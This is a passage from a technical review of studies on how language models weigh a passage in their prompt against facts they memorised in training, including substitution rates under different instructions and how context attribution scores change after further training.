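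The number of worked examples in the prompt also matters. Qwen2.5-7B repeated the old value in 5.4% of claims with no examples and in 12.6% with four. The number of passages, from one to ten, made no significant difference.

Instructions about which source to trust have a much larger effect. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before each of 450 questions, for example one naming the wrong director of a film. Without such instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer about 98% to 99% of the time. On a sample of 100 of these questions, all three always gave the false answer when told to use only the document, but did so only 6% to 12% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. When told to use their own knowledge, Llama 4 Maverick still gave the false answer 51% of the time and DeepSeek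 V3 71%.

The conversation before the question can also change the result. Claude gave the false answer 99% of the time when it saw only the sentence and the question, but 85% of the time when it had already given its own answer in an earlier turn. In the second case, it kept its own answer more often for well-known subjects than for obscure ones.

Asking a model to be careful can make it give more false answers if the same instruction gives the passage priority. On Lai and Huang's questions about events before April 2024, OpenAI's o4-mini gave the false answer 33.9% of the time when told to use both sources and give the answer it believed correct, and 87.0% of the time when told to verify the passage and use it as the primary basis. A further comparison, on 902 questions about later events, suggests that the increase came from the priority and not the checking. Giving the passage priority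 raised o4-mini's rate from 82.3% to 97.3%, and an instruction that also asked for a check lowered it slightly, to 95.6%. The instructions differed in other wording too, so the comparison only approximately separates the two effects.

In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiments, the way a question asked for a country's capital affected how often a model gave the memorised answer, by 80 percentage points or more in the most extreme case. A substitution rate therefore depends on the prompt and the edit as well as the model, so comparing two models requires using the same prompt and edit for both.

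### Attribution scores after a model learns the text

Abbas and colleagues tested models with whatever knowledge they already had from training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) instead taught models the relevant facts, by further training three language models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on a collection of cybersecurity texts, and compared attribution scores before and after. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the subject, answered without any passage, rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B, so the models had clearly learned something relevant.

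Each of the benchmark's 1,987 questions comes with six text segments, three from the collection used in the further training and three from texts left out of it. The researchers used four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, to score how much each segment contributed to the model's answer. They then compared how the segments ranked before and after the training.

The agreement measure gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for identical rankings. Scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six segments would average about 0.3, so the rankings at the low end had little in common. But the study reports no comparison with models trained on unrelated text, and any further training might have changed the rankings somewhat.

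After the training, the scores also fell for the three methods based on the answer's probability. The fourth method, TokenShapley, uses the model's internal representations, and its scores changed only slightly.

In a second experiment, Trinh and colleagues used the scores to guess which segments came from the training texts, treating a low score as a sign that the model already knew the content. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This result is less surprising given that the experiment used only questions the trained model could answer with no text, so deleting either kind of segment may have revealed little about where it came from. The labels also record only where each segment came from, not whether the model used it.

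Trinh and colleagues think a good attribution method should give a supporting segment the same rank whether or not the model has already learned the information in it. That makes sense if the score is meant to show which text supports the answer. If it is meant to show which text the model needs to answer the question, a lower score after training is correct, because a model that has learned a fact can answer without a passage that states it.

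Deleting the evidence sentence tests whether the model can reach the answer without it, using whatever else it has, including its memory. Changing the fact in the sentence tests whether the model's answer changes with it. Suppose the sentence gives the answer as "the Shire" and we change it to "Bree". A model that still answers "the Shire" after the deletion but answers "Bree" after the substitution doesn't need the sentence, but does use it.
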